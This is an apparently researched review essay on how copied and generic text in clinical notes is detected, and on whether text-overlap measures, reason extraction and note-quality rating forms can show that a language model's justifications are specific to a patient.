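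However, the study's design limited what it could show about the effect of copying. Every note in the sample contained copied text, usually between 42% and 67%, so the study had no uncopied notes to compare them with. The reviewer also didn't check typed or templated text, which may have contained just as many errors. Notes with more copied text had more statements for the reviewer to check, which alone could explain part of the correlation.

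The error categories also overlap. One resident's note contained the line "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two imaging studies in the past 24 hours. The reviewer counted this as an error of commission, but the line was also out of date, so the count of 58 outdated statements is probably too low. The count of omissions could be too high, because a reviewer who saw only copied text could have recorded an antibiotic as omitted when the resident had typed it in by hand.

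Grattan and colleagues point out other sources of error in both directions. The reviewer couldn't confirm from the record what a patient had complained of that day, and so will have missed some false statements. An order placed just after a doctor signed the note could also make an accurate note look wrong. With only one reviewer, the study couldn't measure how often a second would have agreed. The notes came from residents in a single unit, where patients' conditions change quickly and copied text presumably goes out of date faster than in an ordinary clinic. The study didn't examine whether the errors affected anyone's care.

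Even so, this audit and a billing review can each catch faults that the other would miss. An auditor looking for individual detail would have accepted the false statement about quetiapine, because it described one patient's treatment. The paragraphs that Noridian rejected might contain nothing false, in which case a reviewer who compared them with laboratory results and drug records would have found no error.

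### AI-written notes

Many clinicians now use an AI scribe, which records their conversation with a patient and drafts a note for them to check. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or medical coding (turning notes into billing codes) rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

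In February 2026, HHS OIG published the *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance*, voluntary guidance on the private insurance plans that Medicare pays to cover its members. These plans receive more money for sicker patients. The law firm Frier Levitt quotes a passage that lists prompts to doctors, "including prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms", among potentially abusive practices. These prompts encourage doctors to add diagnoses that patients didn't have or that made no difference to their care.

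The passage is about unsupported diagnoses, not AI-written notes in general. Adding an unsupported diagnosis is closer to overdocumentation than to cloning, because it makes the record look more specific to the patient. The objection also applies to true diagnoses that had no effect on care.

In an ICD10monitor opinion article, *Why AI-Generated Notes Pose the Same Risks as Chart Cloning*, the compliance specialist Timothy Powell argues that AI-written notes resemble cloned ones and predicts that auditors will spot them just as easily. The signs he lists are stock openings, exhaustive lists of symptoms, contradictions and a style unlike the doctor's own. But he offers no data on how often auditors recognise AI-written notes or how often they mistake a doctor's writing for a model's. Some of his signs are also weak evidence of generic reasoning, since a stock opening such as "The patient is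 a 72-year-old man presenting with" could begin a careful note or a careless one.

*Trust, But Verify!*, UTHealth Houston's advice on auditing AI scribes, recommends familiar checks. Auditors should ask whether notes look cloned and whether the findings are individualised, and treat identical language across encounters as a warning sign. They should also check whether doctors sign drafts without changing them. UTHealth Houston doesn't report how many faulty notes these checks have caught.

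One of its examples is an error that would be hard to catch by comparing notes. An AI scribe writes that the patient's heart has a "regular rate and rhythm", although the doctor never examined it. The phrase would be true of most patients with healthy hearts, so it could appear in many accurate notes. To find the error, an auditor needs to know what happened during the visit. A recording could at least show whether the doctor mentioned an examination, but GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks. GAO also found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy.

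## Does repeated text mean the patient was not considered?

Hospitals and insurers measure copied text largely because they suspect that a doctor who pastes from an earlier note has not thought about the patient's current condition. A redundancy score can't confirm this, because it measures only the text. To test it, researchers need a fact about the patient or the visit that nobody could have pasted into the note.

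### Counselling and blood sugar

Diabetes care offers such a fact. Doctors advise patients with diabetes on diet, exercise and weight, and record this counselling in sentences like "encouraged daily walking". If the counselling takes place and works, the patient's blood sugar should fall. Laboratories can check this by measuring HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects blood sugar over the past two to three months. A common target is below 7%.

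Turchin and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston published a test of this kind in 2011. According to Medical Xpress' *Lifestyle counseling and glycemic control in patients with diabetes* (2011), a press release from the hospital, they used software to track copied counselling records for 5,914 adults with diabetes. Original counselling records were associated with better blood sugar control, but copied records, like no counselling, were not. Turchin concluded that copied material "may not be accurate", which here would mean that some of the recorded counselling never happened.

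This is better evidence for a cloning metric than any comparison of notes, because the blood test didn't depend on the doctor's wording. *Electronic Documentation of Lifestyle Counseling and Glycemic Control in Patients With Diabetes* (2015), a later study of 10,870 adults with an HbA1c of 7% or more, used a graded measure instead of classifying text as copied or original. The researchers calculated the edit distance between counselling sentences in consecutive notes and adjusted it for length, so that identical sentences score 0 and entirely different ones score 1. For example, changing "encouraged daily walking" to "encouraged daily swimming" takes four single-letter edits, and dividing by the 25 characters of the longer sentence gives a distance of 0.16.

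The third of patients whose notes had the most varied sentences took a median of 26 months to get below 7%, compared with 39 months for the third with the least varied. But the amount of text about counselling predicted the outcome at least as well. Patients with the most text took 24 months, and those with the least took 39.

The researchers then adjusted for other differences between patients, including how often they received counselling. Their hazard ratios compare how quickly two groups reach an outcome, with 1 meaning no difference. An increase of 0.15 in distance had a hazard ratio of 1.08, and an extra 45 characters per note had one of 1.27. If these effects compound evenly, going from identical sentences to completely different ones would change the hazard about as much as adding 90 characters per note. A simple character count was therefore a strong alternative to comparing the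 notes.

### Copied counselling and doctors' charges

Zhang, Shubina and colleagues (2013), in *Following the money*, tested whether doctors copy text to overcharge insurers. (The lead author, Mary Zhang, is not the Zhang of the redundancy studies.) American insurers pay for office visits at five levels, and the highest can pay up to ten times as much as the lowest. A doctor can justify a higher level by recording the length of the visit and stating that more than half of it was spent on counselling. A doctor could therefore overcharge by pasting in a description of counselling that never took place.

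The study used the same record system as the 2011 one, with more patients. It covered 155,168 encounters with 16,164 patients between 2000 and 2009, all while the patient's HbA1c was 7% or more. It counted counselling as copied if the sentence was identical to the one the same provider had used for the same type of counselling in the patient's previous note, so a pasted sentence with one altered word counted as distinct. By this rule, 12,527 encounters had copied counselling, 88,970 had distinct counselling and 53,671 had none.

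Copied records were 76.1 times as common within one patient's notes as across the same provider's patients, which suggests that doctors were reusing the patient's previous note. Identical sentences can also come from a template or habit, but then they should turn up in the notes of the doctor's other patients, and they rarely did. The software had a button that copied a patient's entire earlier note into a new one, which made reuse easy.

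The 76.1 to 1 ratio also limits what we can learn about generic text from the counselling studies. Most of the repeated sentences were repeated within a single patient's record and were not stock phrases the doctor used for everyone. The studies therefore test whether old text is still reliable, not whether a doctor who writes the same paragraph for a hundred patients gives them worse care.

Doctors billed 79% of encounters with copied counselling at one of the top two levels, compared with 63% of those with distinct counselling and 49% of those with none. Patients with copied records also tended to be sicker, and sicker patients cost more to treat, so the higher charges are not suspicious in themselves. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the patient's health, the length of the note and other differences, the gap between copied and distinct counselling nearly disappeared for visits with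 no record of counselling time, with the odds of a higher charge only about 7% higher for copied text.

At visits where the doctor recorded counselling time, the odds of a higher charge were 70.5% lower with copied counselling than with distinct counselling, and 46.1% lower than with none. Counselling time could justify a higher charge only at these visits, so they are the ones that test the fraud hypothesis. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if doctors were copying in order to overcharge, but only 2.2% of encounters had a record of counselling time.

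Zhang and colleagues think that doctors pasted in both the counselling and the minutes from an earlier note, but charged for the care they actually gave. If so, the bills were accurate even though the notes were wrong, which would support Turchin's reading of the blood sugar results. But the researchers didn't observe any visits, and they acknowledge that their method couldn't detect a small number of doctors who did copy text to overcharge. All the doctors had their billing audited every year, so copying might be associated with higher charges in places with less supervision.

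### Other explanations for the blood sugar results

None of these researchers randomly assigned patients to have copied notes, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone ever will. Copied notes could therefore be associated with poor blood sugar control for reasons unrelated to missing counselling.

Persistently high blood sugar could lead to copied notes rather than result from them, because the patient keeps coming back and every visit is another opportunity to repeat a sentence. In the 2013 study, patients with copied notes had spent an average of 49.9 months with raised HbA1c, against 31.1 months for the others. The study also counted every patient's first counselling record as distinct, so someone who reached the target after a single session could not have a copied record. If Turchin and colleagues used the same rule in 2011, their method would have produced part of the association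 by itself.

The doctor's workload could also matter. One faculty member told Corby and colleagues, "when I'm busier, I tend to copy/paste more and copy forward more". A busy doctor may also be slower to adjust a patient's medication, which would worsen the patient's blood sugar even if the counselling had taken place as recorded.

Or the counselling may have happened but failed. Suppose a doctor urges a patient to walk every day, and at each of the next three visits learns that he still doesn't. She repeats the advice and leaves the sentence about it in his record unchanged. His blood sugar doesn't improve, and a program marks three of the four records as copied, although she considered his situation at every visit.

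Estimates of the benefit of counselling also vary a good deal, even within this research group. Morrison, Shubina and Turchin (2012), in *Lifestyle Counseling in Routine Care and Long-Term Glucose, Blood Pressure, and Cholesterol*, studied 30,897 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.7 for reaching the HbA1c target with each extra monthly session. The 2011 study had reported 4.35. Different patients or definitions of counselling might explain the gap, but it is still a reason not to rely on the size of the earlier result.

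Researchers can sometimes check an association like this against a randomised trial. BWH Bulletin's *Monthly Lifestyle Counseling Tied to Better Outcomes for Diabetes Patients* (2019) describes a later analysis by Turchin and colleagues of more than 19,000 patients, in which frequent counselling was associated with fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes. Look AHEAD, a randomised trial of a lifestyle programme, had found no such reduction. The programme differed from ordinary clinic advice, so the trial doesn't refute the later analysis. But clinic patients have some influence over the counselling they get, while trial participants are assigned to the programme by chance. Turchin encourages patients to raise the subject themselves, and those who do are probably more motivated to look after their health in other ways too.

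The counselling studies are some evidence that copied text is a warning sign. They don't show how often a copied sentence describes counselling that never took place, which someone would need to know before using a cloning metric to judge a particular doctor.

### The case for repetition

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that much repetition has a legitimate purpose. Some facts about a patient stay true and relevant for years, and other clinicians need to see them. Few clinicians have time to read the whole record, so in practice a fact stays visible only if someone copies it into the latest note. At Penn Medicine, a doctor who saw ten patients in a day, each with a record of median length, would have had about 43,000 words to read.

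Steinkamp and colleagues call the opposite problem scatter, meaning information spread over too many notes. They measure it by the number of notes a clinician would have to read to find 500 words of new text. The average telephone note had 42 new words, so it would take about twelve of them. The average admission note had 798, so one was enough. Most types of note had a lot of either duplication or scatter, though notes on operations had little of either. They therefore warn that a ban on copying would scatter information more widely unless hospitals also changed how records work. They would prefer a single shared document that clinicians edit in place, with a history of every change.

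The trade-off is plausible, but a comparison between types of note is only indirect evidence for it. Telephone notes are short mainly because the calls are short. Testing the effect of a ban on copying would require comparing the same kind of note before and after it. Steinkamp and colleagues also accept that copying can do harm, since an error that has spread through dozens of notes can become impossible to correct.

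The clinicians Corby and colleagues interviewed gave another reason to copy. Pasting a complicated radiology report preserves its wording, so it is more reliable than retyping or dictating the report, which can introduce mistakes.

### An allergy and an examination

Suppose a hospital patient's note on Monday contains two sentences, and both reappear unchanged on Tuesday:

> Allergic to penicillin: throat swelling in 2009.

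> Moves all four limbs, normal strength.

A program that detects copied text treats the two sentences alike. But the allergy is a lasting fact about the patient, so Monday's evidence for it still holds on Tuesday without another test. Leaving the sentence out could lead a colleague to give him a dangerous drug.

The sentence about his limbs describes the result of an examination, so in Tuesday's note it implies that someone examined him on Tuesday. The same text could appear in three situations. The doctor may have examined him, found nothing new and kept the old wording to save time, in which case the note is accurate. Nobody may have examined him, but his strength is still normal, so the sentence is true of the patient but misleading about his care. Or nobody may have examined him, and he can no longer move his legs.

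Hospital rules allow for harmless repetition. The University of Florida College of Medicine – Jacksonville's compliance policy *Usage Copy Paste* (2022) accepts that an examination "may or may not vary" from one encounter to the next, but requires doctors who use templates to take care and review the result.

Repeated text can also be dangerous. MacDonald's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* discusses a hospital patient whose nurse wrote on day 9 that the patient could not move either leg and that the team knew. The patient did not have a repeat MRI scan until day 13, when it showed a collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord in the neck. Surgeons operated urgently, but six months later the patient was still almost completely paralysed below that level. MacDonald links this and similar cases to the misuse of copied and automatically inserted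 text.

Repeated text can also be correct without showing that the doctor considered the patient. If Tuesday's note accurately repeats the penicillin allergy but its plan orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the doctor ignored the allergy when choosing the drug. An auditor who only checked each sentence against the patient's history would miss the mistake, because the allergy line is correct.

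Repetition is most suspicious in sentences that go out of date quickly. The State of Maine's *COPY AND PASTE* warns that text pasted with little or no editing can hide how long a problem has lasted and make changes in a drug's dose unclear. "Headache for three days" is false by the next morning, even if the headache is no better. An auditor could check sentences like this before those about allergies and past operations.

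### Why a measure needs an outside criterion

Researchers often validate a text measure by comparing it with people's judgments of the same text, as when the two physicians rated pairs of sentences for shared information. Those physicians would have rated both of Tuesday's sentences as identical to Monday's. Their agreement with a redundancy score can't show that repetition means neglect, because both the ratings and the score were made without information about what had happened to the patient.

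The criterion has to come from outside the text, and its choice determines what the test can show. Zhang and colleagues used doctors' charges, which bear on fraud but not on whether patients benefited. Blood sugar is closer to what patients care about, but it also depends on drugs, diet and the course of the disease, so a patient can do badly after excellent counselling. The most direct criterion would be an observer's record or a recording of the visit, which would show whether the doctor gave the advice or performed the examination. The 2015 study of counselling sentences also recommends direct observation of care.

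A useful measure should also predict the outside criterion better than a simpler measure does. In the 2015 study, variation in wording didn't clearly predict the criterion better than the amount of text about counselling did.

The same applies to any score for the specificity of a language model's justifications. If evaluators validate it only by asking readers whether a justification sounds specific, they may reward varied wording and added detail. They also need information from outside the justification, such as which facts are decisive.

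## Do text-overlap measures work on language model output?

To use a note-cloning measure on a language model, an evaluator should compare each justification with the model's justifications for other cases. Redundancy scores compare a new note with earlier notes on the same patient, but a model that judges a case for the first time has written nothing about it before. The measure also has to count the same reason as a match when it is worded differently.

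### Choosing the other cases

N-gram methods need little alteration to work across cases. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which presents a software package for finding repetition in model output, includes a score called self-repetition. The program takes each four-word run in a text and counts how many of the model's other texts contain it:

self-repetition = log(N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₖ + 1)

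Here k is the number of four-word runs in the text, and each N is the number of other texts that contain a given run. Suppose the sentence "anticoagulation should be weighed against bleeding risk through shared decision-making" appears in the justifications for 40 other patients. Its ten words make seven runs, so the sum is 7 × 40 = 280 and the score is log 281, or about 5.6 with natural logarithms. A sentence whose runs appear nowhere else scores log 1 = 0.

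The result of a text-overlap measure depends on which other cases the evaluator includes. If all 40 patients have the same stroke score and none has a history of bleeding, the same justification may be right for all of them. Repetition is better evidence of generic reasoning when the cases call for different decisions. The number of cases also affects the result, since a phrase is more likely to appear somewhere in 5,000 justifications than in 50.

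Some repeated wording comes from the prompt. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) measured the overlap in two-word runs between rationales that models wrote and a set of example rationales. The average was 0.152 when the prompt included the examples, compared with 0.086 and 0.093 for two prompting methods that left them out. An evaluator should therefore use the same prompt for every case and discount wording that the prompt supplies. If a hospital's instructions tell the model to "weigh bleeding risk", finding that phrase in a thousand answers is little evidence of how the model reasons.

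### One reason in different words

The generic sentence about anticoagulation is easy to paraphrase. Here are two versions:

> Whether to prescribe a blood thinner depends on balancing stroke prevention against haemorrhage, and he should help decide.

> The patient and his doctor need to discuss if the benefits of treatment outweigh the chance of a serious bleed.

The two versions have no two adjacent words in common, so their redundancy is 0%, and neither shares a three-word run with the original. Yet both would fit the man who has never bled just as well as the man who had a brain haemorrhage three weeks ago.

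Now compare two short justifications that do depend on the facts:

> Start the anticoagulant because he has never had a serious bleed.

> Withhold the anticoagulant because he has recently had a serious bleed.

With three-word windows, nine of the eleven words in each sentence count as duplicated, a redundancy of 82%. The program would flag the two specific justifications as near-copies and pass the two generic ones as original. Training a model to lower its n-gram score might therefore increase paraphrasing without improving the reasons it gives.

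### Compression ratio

A faster way to measure repetition is to join all the model's outputs into one file and compress it. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

If 200 justifications take up 100 kilobytes and compress to 25, the ratio is 4. A more varied set of the same size might compress only to 40 kilobytes, for a ratio of 2.5. The program doesn't have to compare every pair of texts, so it is much faster with thousands of cases. But *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that the ratio correlated closely with most n-gram scores, so its main advantage is speed. The ratio would miss the two paraphrases for the same reason n-gram scores do.

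Length also affects the ratio. In the same paper's comparison of news texts, full articles averaged 452 words and had a ratio of 2.62. The first three sentences of those articles had a ratio of 2.37, almost the same as the 2.36 for summaries by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Judged by compression alone, the journalists' full articles were more repetitive than the model's summaries. The researchers recommend always reporting length with these scores, and also tried cutting every text to the length of the shortest. Cutting justifications this way would be risky, because the decisive reason may come at the end.

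Required wording also raises the compression ratio. If a hospital requires every justification to use the headings "Stroke risk", "Bleeding risk" and "Recommendation", the file will compress well even if the model considers each patient carefully.

### Grammatical templates

Another approach ignores the words and looks for repeated grammar. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word with its part of speech and searched for sequences that recurred across a collection. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only one word, but both run article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The researchers call such a recurring sequence a syntactic template. They used two main measures:

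template rate = texts with at least one template ÷ all texts

templates per word = average templates per text ÷ average words per text

In summaries of film reviews, an average of 95% of the models' outputs contained a template six words long, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. The gap was much smaller in reviews of medical evidence (88.3% compared with 83.3%), because people also write these reviews to a formula. Making the model's choice of words more random hardly changed the rate for film reviews. About three-quarters of one model's templates also appeared in a sample of its training data, which suggests that it learned much of this repeated grammar before it saw the task.

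The template rate can exaggerate the difference between models and people, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The figures for GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the study, show how much this matters:

| Task | Writer | Texts with a template | Templates per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | people | 46.4% | 4.0 |
| Film reviews | GPT-4o | 98.2% | 4.1 |
| Medical evidence | people | 83.3% | 4.9 |
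| Medical evidence | GPT-4o | 95.7% | 1.1 |
| News | people | 36.0% | 1.3 |
| News | GPT-4o | 91.0% | 2.6 |

The human texts in the table are only the reference summaries, which is why the figure for film reviews is above the 38% average. GPT-4o had a higher template rate than people in all three tasks, but after adjusting for length, the difference was clear only in news.

Templates don't solve the paraphrase problem either. The two generic paraphrases about blood thinners share no sequence of four or more parts of speech. The "start" and "withhold" sentences have identical grammar throughout. A template score is better suited to detecting house style, the way a model or an institution habitually builds its sentences, than to detecting an empty reason.

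### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole text, much as BERTScore's numbers represent single words. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' vector lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Embeddings can reflect the related meanings of "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant", so the two paraphrases should get a fairly high score.

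However, it can also give a high score to justifications that only share a topic. A simplified embedding might have just two numbers, the first for how much a text is about anticoagulation and the second for whether it favours treatment. "Start" might be (5, 1) and "withhold" (5, −1). Their cosine similarity is (25 − 1) ÷ 26, or 0.92, although they recommend opposite things. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and few of those numbers have such a clear meaning, but a shared topic can outweigh a decisive difference in the same way.

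In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to measure how similar models' outputs are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each prompt from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

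Random pairs of responses, which mostly answered different prompts, scored 0.1 to 0.2. A score of 0.8 is far above this, but Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs only as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from responses by 43 of the original study's models. They compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, in response to the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

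In one of the original study's settings, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8. On this measure, models therefore repeated themselves about two to three times as much as the shared prompt alone would explain, a much smaller excess than the comparison with random pairs suggested. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

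Both studies compared answers to a single prompt, but detecting generic justifications requires comparing answers across cases. If a model gives the second man's haemorrhage as its reason in all 50 runs of his case, it is being consistent. Giving the same reason for the first man would suggest that the justification is generic. The demanding baseline is still useful for comparisons across cases. Before treating a score of 0.8 as suspicious, an evaluator should find out how similar two justifications are when experts agree that they give different reasons in answer to the same question.

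### Matching the reasons themselves

An evaluator can extract the reasons from each justification and compare those instead of the wording or topic. Both generic paraphrases would become "balance clots against bleeding, then discuss". The "start" sentence would become "no serious bleed, so treat", and the "withhold" sentence "recent serious bleed, so wait". A person or another language model can do the extraction.

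Schaeffer and colleagues used a similar method on metaphors. They had a language model record what each response compared time to, then calculated the effective number of comparisons from the share p of each one:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Suppose eight of ten justifications rest on the balance between the risks of clots and bleeding, one on a recent haemorrhage and one on a mechanical heart valve. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number of reasons is 1.9. If every justification gave a different reason, the number would be 10. A low number isn't necessarily a fault, because eight of the patients may have needed the same reason. To judge it, the evaluator needs to know how many different reasons an expert would give for the same ten cases.

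Lists can inflate this measure. Of 750 responses about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river metaphor, but some listed several metaphors. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when the researchers counted every metaphor, but 1.9 among the responses that chose one. A model that lists every possible consideration in every justification would likewise appear to have a wide range of reasons without applying any of them to the patient.

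Schaeffer and colleagues also found that variety in embeddings can grow much faster than variety in ideas. They told the models to write about twelve topics as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of embedding spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2, while the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain. The idea count is uncertain because the number of responses that couldn't be classified about doubled. Still, an evaluator who relied on embeddings alone might have mistaken new phrasing for new ideas.

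Labels that are too broad or too narrow can mislead. A label as broad as "bleeding history" would group the man who has never bled with the man who bled three weeks ago, although their treatment differs because of that bleed. Labels as narrow as "bled 21 days ago" and "bled 22 days ago" would make almost every justification look unique. Even correct extraction would still flag a legitimate rule, such as the one on aspirin.

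*QUDsim* (2025) compares texts at a more abstract level, by the questions their passages answer. It can show that two stories develop in the same way even when their characters and events differ. By this measure, model-written texts resemble each other more than they resemble human writing. In justifications, though, a shared structure may be desirable. A careful doctor might ask about stroke risk, then bleeding, then heart valves for every patient with atrial fibrillation, so the answers matter more than the questions when judging whether the reasoning is specific to the case.

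### Copied text in AI-assisted notes

In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments in one American health system. Clinicians chose whether to use an AI scribe for each note, and used one for 26,583 notes. An estimated 9.4% of AI-assisted notes contained text copied from earlier documentation, compared with 18.3% of the others.

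Part of this drop may occur because clinicians who start from a drafted note have less need to paste. If the scribe generated the same stock paragraph for every patient with chest pain, none of those paragraphs would count as copied. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that notes with less copied text may be more specific to the visit, but they didn't compare notes on different patients. The percentages are also shares of notes, not of text, as in the Veterans Affairs study.

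Clinicians' choices about when to use the scribe could also explain some of the difference. The typical user turned it on for only about 16% of notes. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have reserved it for patients who could give a clear account of what had happened, and those visits might have produced less copying even without the scribe.

The researchers didn't check whether the notes were correct or complete. They warn that being specific to the visit doesn't prove a note is good, since a scribe can leave out a symptom or invent a finding. An invented finding wouldn't be copied text, and it might well look specific to the visit.

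Others worry that AI scribes make notes more formulaic. In *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, Togunwa and Platt (2026) argue that the tools may make templated or generic text normal, at the expense of detail about the individual. They accept that doctors' own notes already have this problem, but suggest that AI errors may be more uniform and harder to notice. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, Atiku and Olakotan (2026) analysed 484 comments from online forums for clinicians. One commenter could often remember a patient from a distinctive detail in an old note, and expected AI scribes to leave such details out and produce notes that "look similar". The concern is plausible, but one comment can't show how common the problem is.

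The lower rate of copying doesn't refute this worry, because a note can be both newly generated and formulaic. There is little other evidence. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in routine use and found that none had made a structured comparison of the narrative content of AI-written and human-written notes. Some studies have scored AI notes against a reference text, but *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that they typically give one score for the whole note and don't show what content changed. A more useful study would compare notes on different patients with the same complaint, written by the same clinicians with and without an AI scribe.

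### The missing study

No published study appears to have applied note-cloning measures to a model's justifications across different cases, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest is *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026), in which 35 psychiatrists, 24 internists and four language models wrote notes on the same two invented patients, one with depression and one with schizophrenia. The models' notes were longer, repeated more word pairs and used a less varied vocabulary. In the schizophrenia case, the models also used general words such as "family" and "symptoms" where psychiatrists more often named particular symptoms and drugs.

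The choice of measure greatly affected how the notes were grouped. A measure based on the edits needed to turn one note into another separated the models' notes from the doctors', but largely because the models wrote much more. Comparing shared words and phrases didn't clearly separate them. An embedding-based measure mixed them, perhaps because all the notes on a patient contained the same diagnostic terms. The researchers also defined the compression ratio the other way round, as compressed size divided by original size, so a lower ratio in their study means more repetition.

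The paper treats its comparisons as exploratory because it has only four model notes in each specialty's style. It compares notes on the same patient and measures repetition within each note, so it doesn't test whether a model's reasoning about the patient with depression would fit the patient with schizophrenia equally well.

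## Can a reader judge specificity from one output?

A reader can tell from a single justification whether it mentions the decisive facts, but can't reliably tell whether its reasoning depends on them. Human raters have an advantage over text-overlap measures because they understand paraphrase and can notice when a true sentence gives no reason to treat this patient differently from another. Whether their ratings reflect this depends largely on the questions on the rating form.

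### A form for rating medical notes

The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) is a form for rating a medical note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on nine qualities, for a total of 9 to 45. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) adapts it to summaries that language models write from a patient's earlier notes. The adapted version, PDSQI-9, drops the items "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" and adds one on citations and one on stigmatising language.

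The table applies the original items to the generic sentence about shared decision-making, in a note on the man who had a brain haemorrhage three weeks ago. The last column shows how well physicians agreed when they rated AI summaries with PDSQI-9, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Item | The ideal note | Does the generic sentence lose marks? | Agreement |
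|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | contains the latest results and recommendations | yes, if the note omits the haemorrhage | dropped |
| Accurate | is true | no | 0.39 |
| Thorough | covers every issue that matters to the patient | yes, if the note omits the haemorrhage | 0.42 |
| Useful | is extremely relevant and offers valuable information or analysis | perhaps | 0.35 |
| Organized | helps the reader follow the patient's course | no | 0.40 |
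| Comprehensible | is clear | no | 0.15 |
| Succinct | is brief and free of redundancy | no | 0.66 |
| Synthesized | reflects an understanding of the patient and an ability to plan care | probably | 0.31 |
| Internally consistent | doesn't contradict itself | no | dropped |

A generic note can do well on most of this form. It would lose marks for thoroughness and recent results if it left out the haemorrhage, but a writer can satisfy both items by mentioning the haemorrhage without changing the advice.

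The items "useful" and "synthesized" come closest to measuring specificity, and raters have trouble with both. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, which applied PDQI-9 to Veterans Affairs notes, left out "useful" because the researchers found "extremely relevant" too ambiguous to score. PDSQI-9 is meant to make "synthesized" more concrete. A summary gets a 3 if it lists facts without reasoning about them when it could have, and a 5 only if it reasons over the events and sets priorities. But raters first have to decide whether the notes gave the model an opportunity to do this, and they were unanimous on that for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

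Agreement was highest on the new citation item, with an alpha of 0.77. A summary gets full marks when every statement correctly cites its source note and the citations are in order of relevance. The item would expose a sentence with no source in the patient's record. However, a summary could cite the haemorrhage correctly and still give advice that ignores it.

PDSQI-9's headline figure for agreement is higher, at 0.867, close to the 0.83 from the original test of PDQI-9. This figure is an intraclass correlation, and here it describes the reliability of the average score from several raters. If there were five, as in the item-by-item analysis, the standard conversion gives about 0.57 for one rater working alone:

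single-rater reliability = 0.867 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.867) ≈ 0.57

That is almost the same as the overall alpha of 0.575, and it is the more relevant figure if one person will read each justification.

PDSQI-9 also distinguished the best summaries from the worst, but this was fairly easy because the researchers had produced the worst ones by instructing weaker models to make mistakes, such as inventing or omitting facts. Telling a specific summary from an accurate but generic one is probably harder.

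Training matters too. The PDSQI-9 raters practised on shared examples first, and typically spent about ten minutes on each summary, including reading the notes behind it. At an Australian emergency department, untrained doctors and nurses spent two to four minutes scoring each note with PDQI-9, and the two raters' total scores had a correlation of 0.07. One rater gave every note a 4 for accuracy, reasoning that nobody could judge it without having been at the consultation.

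### AI notes and clinicians' notes

Researchers have used versions of PDQI-9 to compare AI scribes with clinicians. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast, each pair made up of a clinician's note and an unedited AI note on the same consultation. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. One senior clinician from the project team rated all the notes, apparently knowing which ones the AI had written.

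*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used 97 recorded visits and two blinded raters for each note. Suki, the maker of the AI scribe being tested, ran the study. Physicians wrote the comparison notes from the recordings and had never met the patients.

| Item (out of 5) | Memon: clinician | Memon: AI | Palm: physician | Palm: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
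| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Organized | 3.89 | 4.67 | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| Succinct | 4.17 | 4.61 | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Synthesized | 4.28 | 4.50 | 4.22 | 4.09 |

The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness and organisation in both studies, and slightly lower for accuracy. They scored higher for synthesis in one study and lower in the other, and chance could explain the difference in the larger study. Palm and colleagues' raters found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, yet preferred the AI note more often (47% to 39%).

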